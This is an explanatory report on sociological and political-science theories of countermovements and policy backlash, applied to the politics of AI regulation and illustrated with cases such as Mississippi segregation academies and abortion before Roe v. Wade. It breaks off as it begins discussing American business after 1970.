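# Countermovements and backlash: does winning on AI regulation create organized opposition?

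## What are countermovements and backlash?

A countermovement is an organized, sustained effort to block or reverse what another movement seeks or has won. The textbook case is the American campaign against abortion, which grew rapidly after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. An older example is employers' resistance to the first large labor unions. Sociologists have studied countermovements since the late 1970s, mostly as part of their work on protest. Political scientists study many of the same events by asking how a new law affects later politics, and the term they use most is backlash.

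Both lines of research are relevant to a familiar worry among campaigners, that a victory will provoke the people who lose by it into reversing it. Campaigners for AI regulation have had reason to share this worry since about 2024, when technology companies and investors began to organize seriously against their proposals.

The losing side in a policy fight seldom becomes a countermovement at once. It first has to gather money, members, allies and some kind of organization in response to the threat, a process called countermobilization. This process can stop before it produces a countermovement, as when a dozen firms sign a joint letter against a bill and then go back to business.

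### How the term developed

Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech-language survey of this research, traces the definitions back to the American sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who in 1977 described a countermovement as a set of opinions in a population opposed to a social movement. Under that definition, a person could belong to a countermovement without ever doing anything. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, addressed this by separating latent preferences, which involve no activity, from mobilized ones. In his example, beliefs against abortion already existed, and were even built into institutions, when the successes of the abortion-rights movement turned them into an active countermovement. So the opinions behind a countermovement may be much older than the movement it opposes, even where its organizations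 are new.

In 1980, Tahi Mottl shifted the emphasis from opinion to action by defining a countermovement as a kind of protest movement, a conscious and organized collective attempt to stop or reverse a social change that an earlier movement promoted. Mottl added that movements challenge groups above them in the social order, while countermovements resist challenges from below.

Two years later, Clarence Lo objected that Mottl's definition was too broad. It would make environmentalists who fight air pollution a countermovement, because they are trying to stop something. Lo also noted that many countermovements push for changes of their own. Lo preferred to define a countermovement as a movement that mobilizes against another social movement. The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because campaigners who want to slow its development are also resisting change. A definition based on resistance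 alone would make them the countermovement and the technology companies the movement.

Lo was less consistent about the politics of countermovements, saying in one place that they could be left-wing or right-wing and in another treating them as a type of conservative movement. Zald's definition doesn't specify a political direction, which suits AI better because regulation has supporters and opponents in both American parties.

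In a 1987 essay, Zald and Bert Useem described countermovements as mobilizing after the movement does, sometimes long after, with the two sides only loosely tied to each other. Opponents come and go, and may fight in separate arenas without meeting. The essay's central claim, quoted in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley 2025), is that movements "create grievances and provide opportunities for organizational entrepreneurs" by attacking established interests and raising other people's costs. An organizational entrepreneur here is somebody who sees that a grievance has no organization yet and sets one up.

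The sequence has since drawn the most criticism. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in 1996 that distinguishing an original movement from its countermovement makes sense early in a conflict but less sense the longer the conflict lasts, and they preferred to call the two sides opposing movements. Regina Werum and Bill Winders, whose work Vidomus also reviews, showed how far positions can shift. Between 1974 and 1999, American supporters of gay rights moved toward the center of political power, while their opponents moved away from it and came to rely more on local referendums. AISLF's *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, a call for papers from the association of French-speaking sociologists, records a similar complaint that the model is mechanical and reduces one side to a reaction to the other. Calling one campaign a response to another therefore requires some evidence of what the second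 campaign's organizers feared, as well as the dates.

### Four meanings of backlash

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, says a policy backlash occurs when a change in policy, or an attempted change, produces "widely noticed resistance". The resistance may come from voters, spontaneous protests, or elites who organize it from above. Because attempted changes count, a bill can provoke a policy backlash even if it fails in the legislature or a governor vetoes it. Patashnik's examples include the backlash against the cap-and-trade bill, a plan to cut carbon emissions through tradable permits, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate.

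Patashnik's definition is loose. Resistance has to be visible, but it need not be large, popular, or successful, so it is fair to ask how backlash differs from ordinary politics, in which somebody objects to nearly everything. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, uses a stricter definition, which treats criticism and debate as part of normal civic life and counts only a substantial and broad-based reaction as backlash. That definition fits reactions among the general public, but it fits less well when the objectors are a small, wealthy industry that can greatly affect a law whatever most people think of it, so Patashnik's is more useful for AI.

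Patashnik's evidence that backlash has spread is similarly loose. He coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned "backlash". The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. The 1960s articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also dealt with health care, trade and immigration. Some of the apparent spread may reflect journalists' growing fondness for the word, and Patashnik offers the count only as a rough indicator.

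A larger difficulty is that newspapers, and often scholars, use "backlash" for four different events. The first is countermobilization. The second is a fall in public support, or opinion backlash, which *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines strictly as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group in response to an event such as a court ruling. (Political scientists use "thermostatic response" for a milder reaction, in which the public wants less *further* change after some change has occurred but has not necessarily turned against the cause.) The third is punishment at elections, when politicians lose votes or office because they backed the policy. The fourth is reversal, when a legislature, court or agency undoes the policy.

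Each can happen without the others. Suppose that a city council bans gas-powered leaf blowers after a campaign by residents who hate the noise.

- The landscaping firms found an association, charge dues and hire a lobbyist. Residents go on liking the ban, the councilors keep their seats, and the ban stands. The city has seen countermobilization and nothing else.
- The firms grumble and buy electric blowers, but lawn-care bills go up, and support for the ban drops from 60 percent to 40 and stays there. Nobody organizes, and the next election turns on schools. This is opinion backlash alone.
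- Support holds at 60 percent, most of it lukewarm. A few hundred angry homeowners, with no group behind them, each decide to vote against the councilor who sponsored the ban, and she loses a close race. Her successor leaves the ban alone.
- One gardener contests a fine, and a judge finds that the council never had the power to pass the ban. It disappears, although the public still likes it and no one campaigned against it.

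The four often occur together, and one may cause another. An association of landscapers might well pay for the advertisements that defeat the councilor. But each needs its own evidence. A new lobbying group's budget doesn't measure public opinion, and a repeal doesn't prove that voters wanted one. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, a later book by the same research group (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues), contrasts organized opposition by elites with "the myth of mass opinion backlash" in its title and subtitle.

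Patashnik also separates backlash from reversal, noting that existing programs remain hard to dismantle even in a polarized era. Republicans fought the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, for a decade after it passed and failed to repeal it. He also doubts that backlashes divide neatly into popular and manufactured ones, since most in his research combine pressure from below with organization from above. He adds that the mere prospect of a backlash can make politicians timid, so that a policy fails before anyone has resisted it, an effect that none of the four events captures.

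### Does industry lobbying count?

Much of the opposition in AI policy comes from companies, investors and trade associations, and sociologists disagree about whether such opponents count as a countermovement.

On the narrow view, a countermovement, like any movement, must have grassroots members who march, write letters, give small sums and attend meetings. A trade association that defends its members' profits is therefore a pressure group rather than a countermovement, and such groups existed long before most modern movements. Zald leaned toward this view in the case of nuclear power. He wrote that its opponents had the character of a mass movement, while the other side "resembles more an institutionalized pressure group", with one or two main associations. He found it hard to imagine the supporters marching on Washington as the opponents had done, though the supporters had far more technical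 expertise. Meyer and Staggenborg likewise allowed that threatened elites may oppose a movement through a pressure group without ever forming a countermovement.

The difference matters because a sponsor can end a corporate campaign by cutting its budget, but can't end a campaign sustained by its members' convictions that way. The two also use different tactics. Zald and Useem observed that companies answer to shareholders and so tend to keep the campaigns they pay for away from disruptive protest, unless a campaign is decentralized enough for its sponsors to keep a public distance from it. Industry lobbies therefore have an incentive to set up front groups, which look independent and can use rougher tactics than their backers could.

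The broad view counts any sustained, organized opposition to a movement as a countermovement, whoever funds it. Richard Gale took this view in 1986, defining countermovements as formal organizations opposed to a movement's goals and adding that they typically represent "economic interests directly challenged by the emergent social movement". This view is now usual in research on climate politics. An article from the American Sociological Association describes a climate change countermovement "grounded in corporate interests". Brulle and Aronczyk's *Environmental Countermovements* (2019) includes corporations, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms, and describes them together as a loosely coordinated amalgam. Furuta and Bromley put free-market institutes such as Britain's Adam Smith Institute in the same category as the American Sheep Industry Association.

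Research on actual campaigns supports the broad view, because they often cross the boundary. E. Bruce Harrison, a publicist, helped to run the chemical industry's response to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. In 1973 he opened a public relations firm in Washington and assembled a coalition against some kinds of environmental control. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, it included corporations, contractors and labor unions, so it is hard to classify under a strict rule about grassroots membership. The Wise Use movement, which opposed environmental restrictions on land in the American West, is also hard to classify. It grew out of a revolt by ranchers and miners, expanded from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995, and had a real local following, but several of its national organizations then joined industry-sponsored coalitions against the Kyoto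 Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Even the nuclear case changed category. By 1982 Useem and Zald were writing about the effort to promote nuclear power under the title *From Pressure Group to Social Movement*.

The narrow view also fits AI poorly because it counts only grassroots opposition. Companies could defeat every bill that advocates put forward, and by that definition the advocates would still have provoked no countermovement. This report therefore uses "countermovement" in the broad sense. Because that sense covers both a campaign backed by thousands of people and one backed by three companies, each campaign needs a separate statement of who funds it and who joins it. Even in the broad sense, the opposition must last, which excludes a joint letter or a single round of lobbying, and it must respond to a movement, which excludes lobbying that a company would have done anyway.

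### The AI setting

AI safety advocates are researchers, nonprofit organizations, donors and some people inside AI companies who believe that the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They ask governments to make developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and allow outside audits, and some of them want to halt the development of more powerful systems. Labor unions, privacy groups and child-safety campaigners have also pressed for many of the rules now in dispute, so a victory for regulation is not always a victory for AI safety advocates. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September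 2024. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses and the makers of general-purpose models, and takes effect in stages. Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one. Federal preemption, which much of the AI industry and the Trump administration have sought since 2025, would override AI laws that American states have passed.

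## Why would winning create an opponent?

Most laws leave somebody worse off, and most of the people they hurt complain for a while and then adapt. *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach, but it also covers changes that met little organized resistance. SoRelle's (2025) review of the book lists the deregulation of air traffic control, the bailout of the savings and loan industry, and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions as examples. An explanation of countermovements has to account for these cases as well as the ones that provoked backlash.

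Meyer and Staggenborg gave the best-known explanation in a 1996 article based mainly on the American conflict over abortion. They describe the two sides, in a passage that Brulle and Aronczyk quote, as making competing claims on the state and vying for media and public attention. A gain for one side therefore usually changes what the other can do next.

### Meyer and Staggenborg's three conditions

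*Strange Bedfellows* (Dorf and Tarrow, 2014) summarizes the theory that three conditions lead to a countermovement: the movement shows signs of success, its success threatens some part of the population, and influential allies are available to help the opposition organize.

Signs of success matter because opposing a movement takes time and money, and few people will spend either on stopping one that seems likely to fail. A bill clearing a committee or a court agreeing to hear a case may be enough to draw opposition, even if the movement hasn't won anything yet. Many potential opponents first learn that the movement exists from news coverage of these events.

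The threat can be to people's values or standing as well as their income. Meyer and Staggenborg expected opponents to sustain a countermovement more easily when they could present a narrow dispute as part of a wider conflict over values. For example, a zoning dispute that mainly interests the neighbors can recruit people who live far away if opponents present it as a dispute about the family.

Allies supply what a new opposition lacks, such as money, access to officials and a reputation. They may be legislators, churches, a political party or rich individuals. Patashnik said on the podcast Trending Globally that a key question is whether others in a losing group's political network will amplify its grievance. These allies usually want something for themselves, such as an issue for the next election.

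### Why partial victories provoke more opposition

Meyer and Staggenborg expected the most countermobilization when a movement has neither crushed its opponents nor failed hopelessly. They gave no figures, but some invented ones show the reasoning. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 million and a campaign against it would cost $1 million. If the rule is almost certain to survive, the campaign might raise the chance of defeating it by 2 percentage points, which is worth $200,000 to the industry, less than the campaign costs. If the rule passed by one vote and faces a lawsuit, the same campaign might raise the chance by 30 points, which is worth $3 million. If the rule never had a chance of passing, the industry has almost no loss to prevent.

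People who act from conviction may not calculate like this, and a crushing defeat might make them angrier. Still, the conflict over same-sex marriage began roughly as the theory predicts. Three couples sued the state of Hawaii in 1991, and in 1993 the state's highest court sent their case back to a lower court. The ruling didn't give the couples a win, but it made one look possible, and conservatives feared that other states would have to recognize Hawaiian marriages. Dorf and Tarrow recount that by the end of 1996, when no American state yet recognized same-sex marriage, Congress had passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which defined marriage for federal purposes as between a man and a woman, and states had passed fifteen similar laws.

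Decisive victories are harder to identify in advance. The Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling looked decisive because no legislature could simply overrule it, but opponents could still seek a constitutional amendment, restrict public funding, and work to change who sat on the Court. A victory is decisive only if the losers have no other way to challenge it, which is rare in the United States.

### Divided authority and shifting venues

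The theory therefore depends heavily on the structure of American government. Congress, the president, the courts, fifty states and thousands of local governments all hold some power, and a group that loses before one of them can try another, a move called venue shift. A loser may also change the scale of the conflict by taking a state dispute to Washington or a national one to the states. SoRelle describes Patashnik's version of the same idea, in which opponents "shop" for policymakers they can persuade.

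Divided authority prolongs a conflict by giving losers a reason to keep going and by making most victories partial, since a law in one state doesn't settle the issue in the other forty-nine. Patashnik adds that the growth of federal policy has made achievements more provisional, because so much depends on who holds office next. Losers can reasonably hope to do better after the next election. The theory predicts shorter fights where one government holds most of the power and expects to keep it, though the losers may be just as dissatisfied.

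Meyer and Staggenborg's most original claim was that each side becomes part of the other's political opportunity, meaning the features of the political setting that make mobilizing more or less likely to succeed. Earlier writers had mostly treated those features, such as a friendly president or a split in the governing party, as background. In a long conflict, the other side's recent actions may be the most important feature.

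After several Colorado cities banned discrimination against gay people, the state's voters passed a measure removing those protections. The Supreme Court struck the measure down in *Romer v. Evans* (1996). Dorf and Tarrow argue that the ruling discouraged conservatives from pursuing broad antigay laws and pushed them toward the narrower subject of marriage, while it encouraged gay-rights lawyers to think that courts might side with them in other cases.

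One side's choice of venue can also force the other to follow. Conservative groups made heavy use of referendums, where gay-rights groups were weak. The gay-rights groups could hardly stay away from a vote on their own rights, so they moved money from lawsuits and lobbying to elections. Amy Stone, whose research Dorf and Tarrow cite, found that the referendums hurt the movement but also made it learn electoral techniques. A movement that has just won in a legislature may likewise have to defend the law in court next, which takes different skills and a different budget.

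### What the losers stand to lose

The three conditions don't specify who will feel threatened or whether those people can do anything about it. Patashnik gives a similar explanation, with motives, means and opportunities in place of threat and allies, but he is more specific about motives, which he traces to the policy's design.

The most familiar motive is concentrated costs. Imagine a rule that costs five companies $20 million each and saves 50 million customers $2 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while no customer will spend an afternoon defending the rule to save $2. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) concludes that policies serving scattered or poorly organized people are especially vulnerable, because the beneficiaries may not defend them. Rules on frontier models follow this pattern, since a handful of developers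 bear most of the direct cost, while any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe benefits everyone a little.

Other motives have less to do with money. People who depend on an existing arrangement, or are attached to it, may see a change as a loss of status. They may resent benefits going to people they consider undeserving, or feel that a policy ignores what voters wanted. When transgender people gained antidiscrimination protections in North Carolina, opponents lost nothing material, but SoRelle argues that they perceived a loss of status and mobilized because of it.

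SoRelle would perhaps reserve "backlash" for reactions to lost status, and doubts that the term adds anything when patients organize over the cost of their health insurance or an interest group defends its funding. Under that definition, most companies' opposition to AI regulation would not count as backlash.

A group with a motive to oppose a policy still needs money, members or an organization to keep up a campaign. Groups that already have these can respond within weeks. Where no opposition appeared, a lack of resources may sometimes be a better explanation than contentment.

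The dislike of losing can also help the winners once a policy is in place. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a threat to an existing policy draws attention to it and triggers loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would value an equal gain. People who took little interest in a new benefit may care a lot when somebody tries to take it away. So the stronger motive can shift over time from those who lost when the law passed to those who would lose if it were repealed.

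### When losing makes a group stronger

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe has argued that some groups gain strength from a defeat, though one would expect it to weaken them, since donors and members like to back winners. According to Barnard College's summary, his 2021 article on "post-loss power building" examines how organized groups have used policy losses to build power, with the National Rifle Association (NRA) as its example.

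How a defeat affects a group's members depends on how the group explains it to them. The NRA has more often presented new gun laws as attacks on the kind of people its members are than as technical mistakes that will not reduce crime, which members might shrug off. Members who believe they are under attack come to see gun ownership as part of who they are, feel closer to other owners, and become more willing to write letters and vote on the issue. By the time the next bill arrives, the organization's members are more committed than they were before the defeat.

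Lacombe read more than 900 issues of *American Rifleman*, the NRA's flagship magazine, from 1930 to 2008 and concentrated on 422 staff editorials about gun control, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. In Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership*, he reports that nearly three-quarters of the editorials framed gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identities. The editorials also portrayed gun owners as patriotic, self-sufficient citizens, in contrast to politicians, lawyers and the media.

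That is good evidence of what the NRA's leaders wrote, but weaker evidence that losing made the organization stronger, because the magazine used the same framing across almost eighty years of victories and defeats. The argument also depends on the group already having a shared identity. Hunters and target shooters had one before anyone regulated them, but it is less obvious what identity the members of a software trade association would share.

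Some groups that lose a policy fight also lose the resources to recover. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, studied laws that a conservative network promoted across American states against public-sector unions. The laws led to large and lasting declines in the unions' membership rates and revenue, which left them with much less capacity for the next fight. The NRA fared differently mainly because gun laws restricted some of what its members could own but left its dues and mailing lists alone. Most regulation of companies resembles the gun laws in this respect, since a firm that must file safety reports still has its lobbying budget.

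### Reopening the fight on another issue

Losers sometimes stop defending their old position because the defeat has made it disreputable. Weaver's *Frontlash* (2007) describes how they can mobilize again around a different issue. Her example is the rise of harsh crime policy in the United States after the civil rights victories of the 1960s.

The process begins with a defeat that also changes what people can respectably say. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, national politicians could no longer argue openly for segregation without serious political damage. But the politicians who had fought the act still held office, many in influential positions, and their views had not changed. They looked for a way to oppose the civil rights agenda without breaking the new norms, and settled on crime as their issue. When riots broke out in American cities, these politicians could dismiss the grievances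 of the people involved by describing the riots as lawlessness.

If such a campaign goes well, its promoters come to control how most people understand the new issue. Their rivals then face a bad choice. Liberals in the late 1960s risked looking soft on crime or, worse, seeming to excuse riots, so they moved toward the conservative position. Weaver calls this strategic pursuit. It meant endorsing the conservative account of the problem and giving up much of their own program, which had emphasized the social causes of crime. Agencies and interest groups then grew up around the new policies. The number of Americans in prison rose sixfold between 1973 and the end of the century.

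In Weaver's account of frontlash, elites acted first and strategically. She contrasted this with the usual story of white backlash, in which ordinary voters reacted after liberals went too far. She also complained that users of the backlash story never say how large a reaction has to be to count, or why some racial reforms provoked none. Her example of such a reform is the creation of congressional districts with nonwhite majorities. Conservative politicians benefited from these districts, so they had little reason to stir up opposition.

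One objection is that crime really was rising, steeply in the case of murder, and that governments would have responded anyway. Weaver accepts that rising crime is part of the explanation, but argues that it had been rising for almost a decade before politicians defined it as a national problem, and that higher crime cannot by itself explain why legislators chose longer sentences for the same offenses over prevention. Her argument is fairly convincing about the form the policy took, but less convincing about whether some kind of crackdown would have come without the civil rights movement, since nobody can observe that.

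Defeated groups also have options other than frontlash. Weaver points out that opponents of affirmative action didn't need to change the subject, because they could openly appeal to the accepted norm of treating people alike regardless of color. Changing the subject is most useful to people whose original case has become hard to make in public, and companies that dislike a regulation can usually say so openly.

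### Opponents who move first

In all of these accounts, the movement acts first and its opponents respond. Dorf, a law professor, and Tarrow, a political scientist, argue that in the case of same-sex marriage the opponents acted first, a process they call anticipatory countermobilization.

Until about the mid-1990s, marriage was a low priority for most American gay-rights organizations, which had other problems and doubted that they could win. The Hawaii lawsuit did not come out of a campaign by the main groups. But conservative organizations saw a popular issue. They claimed that modest local laws against discrimination would eventually lead to same-sex marriage, and they campaigned to ban it before it had much chance of becoming legal.

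The bans on same-sex marriage passed easily, partly because people who defend the status quo don't have to overcome inertia. But the bans also made marriage an issue for people who had not been thinking about it. Same-sex couples, many of them new to politics, pressed the established organizations to fight back. The organizations took up marriage reluctantly at first, then seriously. On this account, opponents of same-sex marriage who mobilized early helped create the campaign they feared.

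Dorf and Tarrow interviewed ten leaders of the movement in 2012, all trained as lawyers and all active since at least the early 1990s. To avoid influencing the answers, they asked about their theory only after each person had explained the turn to marriage. All ten said the main reason for not acting sooner was that the public wasn't ready. One had regarded marriage equality as "pie in the sky". Half named the court cases in Hawaii and Vermont as catalysts, because they showed that a lawsuit might succeed.

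Those last answers fit a simpler explanation, that the movement took up marriage because courts had begun to make it winnable. Ten people recalling events from up to twenty years earlier cannot settle how much the conservative campaign contributed, and none of them came from the conservative side. Dorf and Tarrow acknowledge that their research does not definitively prove their account. Their account also differs less from Meyer and Staggenborg's than it first appears to. Conservatives were reacting to real successes, the local antidiscrimination laws and the first Hawaii ruling, even though the victory they organized against had not yet happened.

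### Beating a target and changing the field

Bert Useem, who wrote about countermovements with Zald in the 1980s, returned to the subject with Jack Goldstone in *The Paradox of Victory* (2022), which distinguishes victory from success. A movement wins a victory when its immediate target gives in, as when a university president resigns or a company drops a product. It succeeds when the change lasts, which depends on the wider field, meaning everyone else with a stake in the dispute, including possible allies, rivals, funders, legislators and people who have not yet taken a side.

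The paradox in their title is that the way a movement wins a victory can prevent its success. Campaigners who concentrate on one authority may force a quick concession without winning over the rest of the field, or while antagonizing it. Donors, politicians or the public may then turn against the concession, and sometimes against the institution that made it.

Useem and Goldstone compared two similar student movements. Both wanted changes in university personnel and in how their universities handled racial issues, and their initial victories were equally clear. One movement built a coalition that extended well beyond the protesters, and the changes it won lasted. The other had not built such a coalition, and the consequences were mostly the opposite of what it had wanted.

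The comparison is useful because it holds the type of movement and the type of demand roughly constant. But two cases are too few to rule out other differences between the universities, such as their finances or state politics. A movement in friendly surroundings will also find it easier both to recruit allies and to keep what it wins, so the surroundings could explain the outcome more than the coalition does. Useem and Goldstone add examples from other American protests and from revolutions, which show that the pattern recurs but not how often movements with narrow support keep their gains anyway.

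Even so, the distinction fills a gap in Meyer and Staggenborg's account, in which opposition depends mainly on how much progress a movement makes. Useem and Goldstone suggest that it also depends on whose support the movement won. Two laws with the same text might meet different reactions if half the industry supported one and all of it opposed the other.

### How well does the theory hold up?

"Signs of success" are easy to find once a countermovement exists. Nearly every active movement has recently won something, even if only a sympathetic hearing or a favorable poll, so a historian who knows when opposition appeared can look back and choose the event that seems to have caused it. Allies are also easy to find, because a countermovement that survives long enough to be studied will have gained some.

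Sociologists know this problem well from the broader concept of political opportunity. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) repeat an earlier warning that the concept could become "a sponge" for every aspect of a movement's surroundings. When they tested it on civil rights protest, the founding of organizations and policy outcomes, the results varied significantly with how broadly they defined opportunity and which outcome they were explaining. A researcher who can choose the definition after seeing the results can therefore often find support for the theory.

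Some movements have also arisen without favorable conditions. *Appendix A*, a table in a Stanford University Press volume, codes cases for several kinds of political opportunity, including elite allies and divisions among elites. The Communist movement in Alabama in the 1930s scores zero on every one, and faced intense repression. The second Ku Klux Klan, by contrast, scores for growing access to the political system and for elite allies. Threat may make up for missing opportunities. Almeida (2019) notes that people can live with a grievance for decades, and are more likely to act on it together when an opportunity or a threat appears. Allies probably make a countermovement more likely and more effective without being strictly necessary.

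The additional mechanisms make the theory richer but also harder to refute, because someone free to choose among them can explain any outcome. If opponents organize after a victory, they are reacting to it, and if they organize before it, they are anticipating it. If they organize around a different issue, that is frontlash. If they don't organize at all, the victory was decisive or they lacked allies. Each explanation may be right in a particular case.

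The three conditions are even less useful for predicting how strong a reaction will be. Both a small association of a dozen firms and a national campaign with a hundred million dollars could satisfy them. The motives and means that Patashnik describes are somewhat better for this, because an observer can estimate before a bill passes how much it will cost, how few organizations will pay, and what those organizations can afford to spend. Nobody has turned these estimates into a formula, but they at least allow a prediction that could be proved wrong.

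### Four checks for a claimed case

Because the theory fits so many outcomes, a claim that a particular victory created its own opposition needs separate evidence. The earlier example of the leaf-blower ban and the landscapers' association applies here too.

1. Did mobilization follow the success? The relevant dates are those on which opponents founded organizations, hired staff and began to spend, and they need a baseline. If the association's budget had doubled every year for five years before the ban, another doubling afterward is no sign of a reaction. For opposition that came before the victory, the comparison should be with an early success that opponents demonstrably knew about, such as a committee vote they attended.

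2. Was the campaign aimed at what the movement won? An association that spends its money trying to repeal the ban passes. One that spends it on cheaper parking permits probably doesn't, even if it was founded the week after the vote. A claim of frontlash needs more, because there the subject has changed by definition. Weaver could point to the same politicians fighting first against civil rights and then for tougher crime laws, and some continuity of people or money of that kind is the least one should ask for.

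3. What reasons did the founders give? Letters, minutes and fundraising appeals from the time are worth more than interviews many years later. They still need care. A fundraiser has an incentive to exaggerate the threat, and a company may prefer to talk about innovation or small businesses when its main concern is its own costs. Private documents that agree with the public ones are the best evidence, and rarely available.

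4. Would another cause have produced the opposition anyway? The landscapers might have organized because of a new wage law, or because the trade had grown large enough to afford a lobbyist. The best test is a comparison with similar cities that passed no ban. If landscapers organized there too, at about the same time and on the same scale, the ban explains little. If they organized everywhere but spent three times as much in the city with the ban, it explains some of the size of the opposition and not its existence.

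## What happened after other movements won?

Few historical cases have enough evidence for all four checks. The growth of private schools for white children in Mississippi around 1970 comes closest, because researchers can compare counties where the schools flourished with counties where they barely appeared.

### Private schools in Mississippi

The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, but the ruling changed little in Mississippi for fifteen years. White residents responded by founding the Citizens' Councils, a network of largely middle-class segregationists. When local civil rights chapters circulated petitions for desegregation in five towns, the Councils printed the signers' names in full-page newspaper advertisements, and firings and boycotts followed. School districts later adopted "freedom of choice" plans, which let parents pick any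 school in the district, but 88 percent of Black students still attended all-Black schools under these plans.

In October 1969, the Supreme Court ordered thirty Mississippi districts to desegregate in the middle of the school year (*Alexander v. Holmes County*). Within ten months, 146 of the state's 148 districts had replaced their freedom-of-choice plans with plans for full integration.

Andrews (2002), in *Movement–Countermovement Dynamics and the Emergence of New Institutions*, traced what white families did next. Enrollment in private academies nearly quadrupled between the 1968–69 and 1969–70 school years and almost doubled again the year after, when they taught just under a fifth of the state's white students. Enrollment in Catholic and other older private schools hardly changed. The legislature helped the new schools by paying each private school student $240 a year toward tuition,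 local banks made loans, and parents and students in Canton spent part of their Christmas break turning a former tent factory into a school.

To explain why academies enrolled more students in some counties than in others, Andrews compared 81 of the state's 82 counties using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. His estimates imply that counties covered by the *Alexander* order had about twelve times the academy enrollment of otherwise similar counties. The multiple is so large partly because some counties had almost no academy students. Enrollment was also higher where Black children made up more of the school-age population, where more civil rights volunteers had worked in the summer of 1964, and where the Citizens' Councils or the Ku Klux Klan had organized earlier. White families' income made no detectable difference, which surprised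 Andrews because new schools are expensive, and he concluded that organization mattered more than money.

The result for the court order is strong. The results for earlier organizing by either side are weaker. They are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance, and would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-tailed test. The covered counties were also not a random sample, because civil rights lawyers and the Justice Department had chosen where to sue.

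Academy enrollment had already been growing slowly through the 1960s, before the order, and according to Mississippi Free Press' *White Flight in Noxubee County*, some academies had opened in anticipation of a final ruling. The victory probably sped up this growth. One supporter said the court orders had given the academies "five to ten years of growth compressed into one year".

The ruling stood, but the private academies survived. *Integrating Neighborhoods, Segregating Schools*, a study of the South in the 1990s, found that white flight to private schools had not lessened since the 1970s. Meyer and Staggenborg expected a decisive victory to discourage opponents, and in one sense *Alexander* did, because a teacher in Canton reported that local whites thought the battle with the federal government was over. But the order bound only public schools, so its opponents stopped trying to reverse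 it and paid for private schooling instead.

### Abortion before and after Roe

Many Americans believe that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that legalized abortion nationwide, created the anti-abortion movement. The columnist David Brooks wrote in 2005 that the justices had "set off a cycle of political viciousness and counter-viciousness". People who hold this view often conclude that campaigners should work through legislatures instead of courts.

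Greenhouse and Siegel (2011), in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, found that opponents of abortion were organizing nationally almost six years before the ruling. In April 1967, when hardly any state had changed its law, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops budgeted $50,000 for a national campaign against reform. The bishops said at the time that they were responding to the growing number of states with campaigns to liberalize abortion law, which had risen from 12 to 31 since the previous September. Their money helped organize the National Right to Life Committee, which is still a leading antiabortion group.

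From 1967 to 1970, twelve states began to allow abortion in limited circumstances, such as rape or a danger to the woman's health, and four others allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. Reformers' progress stopped in 1971 and 1972. Attempts to liberalize the law failed in twelve states, and New York's legislature voted to restore its old ban, but Governor Nelson Rockefeller vetoed the bill. Yet in a 1972 Gallup poll, 64 percent of Americans and 56 percent of Catholics agreed that the decision should belong to a woman and her doctor. Well-organized opponents were blocking a fairly popular reform before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade.

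So *Roe* did not start the opposition. But the evidence is compatible with the broader claim that a movement's progress provokes its opponents, since the bishops were reacting to signs of success in legislatures. This history gives campaigners little reason to expect that avoiding the courts will prevent a backlash.

It is less clear whether *Roe* made the conflict bigger. Evangelical Protestants, later a mainstay of the antiabortion movement, had mostly stayed out of the conflict before the ruling. In 1971 the Southern Baptist Convention supported legal abortion in cases of rape, severe fetal deformity or likely damage to a woman's health, including her emotional health. Greenhouse and Siegel attribute much of the later escalation to party strategy. Richard Nixon's advisers had him attack abortion in the 1972 campaign to win over Catholic Democrats, and Republican strategists returned to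 the issue in the late 1970s. Republicans did not become more opposed to abortion than Democrats until the late 1980s, about fifteen years after the ruling, which is a long delay if the ruling was the main cause.

Greenhouse and Siegel do not claim that the earlier conflict caused the later one, and they accept that no history of the years before *Roe* can settle how people received it. *Bridging the Great Divide*, a published response, argues that an account built on party politics and the Catholic Church leaves out many other factors. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, so the countermovement did reverse the victory, after almost half a century.

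### American business after 1970

Around 1970, the consumer and environmental movements won more from the federal government than in any comparable earlier period. Congress passed a much stricter Clean Air Act, and the government set up new agencies for the environment, workplace safety and consumer products. Many of the new rules applied to all industries, so companies that had seldom worked together now had the same complaints.

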